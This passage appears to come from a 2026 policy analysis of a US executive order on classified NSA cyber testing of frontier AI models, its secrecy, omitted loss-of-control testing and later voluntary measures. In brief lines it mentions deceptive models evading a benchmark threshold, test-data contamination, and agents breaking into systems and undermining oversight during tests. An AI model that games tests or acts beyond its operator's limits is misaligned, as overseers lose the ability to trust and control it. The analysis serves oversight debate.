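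Members of Congress from both parties have taken the report seriously, but their letters do not prove it. In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, the Republican senator Budd (2026) refers to "reports" that CAISI had received such a direction, so he had presumably not seen it himself. In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that CAISI's results were "no longer being published". Yet his letter quotes a July evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

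CAISI probably did receive an instruction, because ABC News also found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But no public document contains the instruction, and its scope is unclear. It is not part of Executive Order 14409, so this or a later administration could lift it without changing the order.

### What safety organisations had asked for

IAPS published its ten requests after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before Trump signed the order. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an earlier paper from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposed something larger. It called for an expanded centre named CAISI+, with a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year instead of about $10 million, and secure computers that could hold a company's model without exposing it to theft. FAS wrote its memo on trusted partners in response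 to the order, so the memo could not have shaped it.

| Request | Who made it | What the order does |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | IAPS and FAS | Partly adopted: voluntary, up to 30 days, cyber only |
| AI tools to defend public networks and infrastructure | IAPS | Largely adopted, but without new money |
| A hub for information on AI risks, under the director of national intelligence | IAPS | Altered: a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws |
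| A reserve of cleared experts for emergencies | IAPS | Altered: more hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| A larger CAISI with a basis in law | IAPS and FAS | Left out: the NSA decides and NIST advises |
| Tests for loss of control | IAPS and FAS | Left out |
| Tests of models that companies keep for their own use | IAPS | Unclear: covers models "under development", but ties access to a planned release |
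| Independent evaluators | IAPS, and FAS after the order | Left out |
| Annual reports to Congress | FAS | Left out |
| Public criteria for trusted partners | FAS, after the order | Left out |

Some of the omissions are unsurprising, because a president cannot appropriate money or write a statute by executive order, and CAISI's larger budget depended on Congress. But Trump could have given CAISI the lead in testing, and he chose the NSA instead. The FAS memo accepts this choice for practical reasons, since CAISI has too few staff to test many models within 30 days and the order keeps the decision among security agencies.

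Loss of control is the most important omission. IAPS wanted CAISI to test for it and measure how far models could automate AI research, and FAS wanted tests for deception and power-seeking. The order's benchmark measures how well a model can attack or defend computers, but a test for loss of control has to examine what the model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything. A deceptive model with modest hacking skills could score below the threshold while an obedient one scores above it. The benchmark does give some indirect evidence about loss of control, but only about a model's ability to cause it, because a model that is good at breaking into computers would also be better at escaping from its developer's systems.

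Britain's AI Security Institute already runs tests that can reveal warning signs of loss of control, and the American government could have used its 30 days to run similar ones. No agency knows how to certify a model as safe from loss of control, and a column in Semafor doubted that any lab, nonprofit or government body could settle the fear that people might one day lose control of AI. A defender of the order could point to this limit, but it is a poor reason to leave the subject out when tests can still find warning signs.

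The order also barely addresses models that companies never release. Joe O'Brien of IAPS argues that developers use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them, either because they are too dangerous to sell or because they speed up the company's own research. A company could keep such a model for years without reaching the stage at which the order invites it to offer access.

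IAPS wrote that the order "advances several recommendations" from its memo, but this overlap does not prove influence. Mythos alarmed officials and think tanks at the same time, and both could have arrived at testing and better cyber defence independently. No public record shows that anyone copied text from either organisation. The order also differs from both on who should lead, which suggests that its drafters had their own priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security.

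### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for a classified benchmark is strong. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that detailed tests of offensive skill could show attackers how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Leaked test questions could also end up in a model's training data, and the model would then score well by remembering the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it.

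These reasons do not apply to the framework. It contains the terms on which companies share models, such as confidentiality rules and the choice of partners, and the order does not classify it. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" something to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House could remove any commercial details that companies want to protect and publish the rest.

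Outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. If it is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too low, testers will spend time on harmless ones. Scores near the threshold would also depend partly on luck. On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 tasks, where a model must pass half to be covered, a model that would pass 47% of such tasks in the long run would reach the threshold about one time in five. Every benchmark has some error of this kind, and a developer that disagreed with the NSA's result could not repeat the test.

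The NSA also helps write the standard and then decides who meets it. The FAS memo describes this as a weakness because no outsider can catch a mistake. It adds that developers have less reason to volunteer for a test they cannot examine.

Equal treatment is even harder to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies outside the meetings did not learn the framework's contents. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers mostly missed the preview, and that groups from the left and right jointly asked for the framework to be published.

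A security company chosen as a trusted partner could use early access to a powerful model to find and fix flaws months before its competitors. The FAS memo warns that officials may favour companies they already know. It cites a cybersecurity partnership the government started in 2021, whose first members were mostly large technology and security companies. Advisers to the agency running it later told the agency to explain more clearly how others could join. The Center for American Progress describes a worse hypothetical abuse, in which an administration secretly gives its own party early access before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but under the present rules the public would have no way of knowing.

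### Letting someone else check

The government could publish an unclassified summary of each review. Intelligence agencies already write reports with a "tear line", below which the text omits secret details so that more people can read it. Hersman wants to use such summaries to pass threat information to AI companies, and the same method could inform the public. The government might disclose, for example, that the NSA tested a model for 22 days and found it above the threshold, and that the developer then strengthened two safeguards. This would not help attackers, and it would show whether reviews change anything, though readers would have to trust the agency's account of its own work.

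Outside assessors with security clearances could check the work. The FAS memo suggests using a federally funded research centre such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (RAND also operates centres of this kind). The centre would run the classified tests and report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was inconclusive. The NSA director would still make the decision. The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards.

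This is the best of the proposals for catching technical errors, but the assessors would be less independent of the government than of the developers. The Pentagon funds the centres the memo names, so a centre that repeatedly told the NSA it was wrong would be criticising part of the department that funds it. Congress could reduce this problem by funding the assessments separately.

Congress is also well placed to check that the government treats companies equally, because its committees can read classified material and compare cases. A useful annual report would list every model reviewed, how long each review took, which companies became trusted partners and why the government turned others down. The order doesn't require such a report, but Congress could do so by law. The Center for American Progress also wants companies to be able to challenge restrictions in court. Committee members who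 find unfair treatment may be unable to describe it publicly, so the annual reports would work best alongside public summaries.

### From the August framework to December

The best account of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites unnamed people briefed on it. They said it covers only closed-source models (those whose weights are private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, companies would keep the model in a secure environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several agencies, who would take part in the review, encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

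Test results arrive only a few weeks before launch, which limits what the review can achieve. A developer can add a filter to a nearly finished model but is unlikely to retrain it in response to a result. Excluding open models leaves another gap, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copied it. The administration may not have wanted to burden developers who give their models away, and a review of American companies would not cover a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 in any case.

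The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose institute depends on that access.

By then Trump had added a second voluntary scheme, an accord on AI safety that he and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, make an internal team responsible for this, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board supervise the work. Unlike the framework, the accord is public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission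 could therefore act against a company that broke its promises, even though the accord is voluntary. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not specify when the government may step in.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). IAPS had wanted Clayton's office to collect information about AI risks, but the force's purpose is to coordinate the government's work so that America stays ahead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

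Federal guidance took up loss of control on 16 October, when CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices for developers with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. That summer, AI agents had broken into real systems during tests. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the agencies' definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies advise developers to restrict agents' internet access, test their shutdown procedures, bring in outside evaluators and report near misses. This advice is much closer to what safety organisations had asked for than anything in the June order. It also shows that the testing centre can still publish guidance, whatever has happened to its test results.

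The force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce how they plan to monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas", to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The reported milestones do not include publishing the audits. As of early December, none of the deadlines had passed.

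If the companies keep their promises, auditors will finally check for loss of control under an arrangement the White House supports. But the companies will choose and pay these auditors. The NSA, which is independent of the companies and has far more expertise, tests only for cyber capabilities. The administration could improve on this without a new law by adding tests for uninstructed behaviour to the NSA's existing review.
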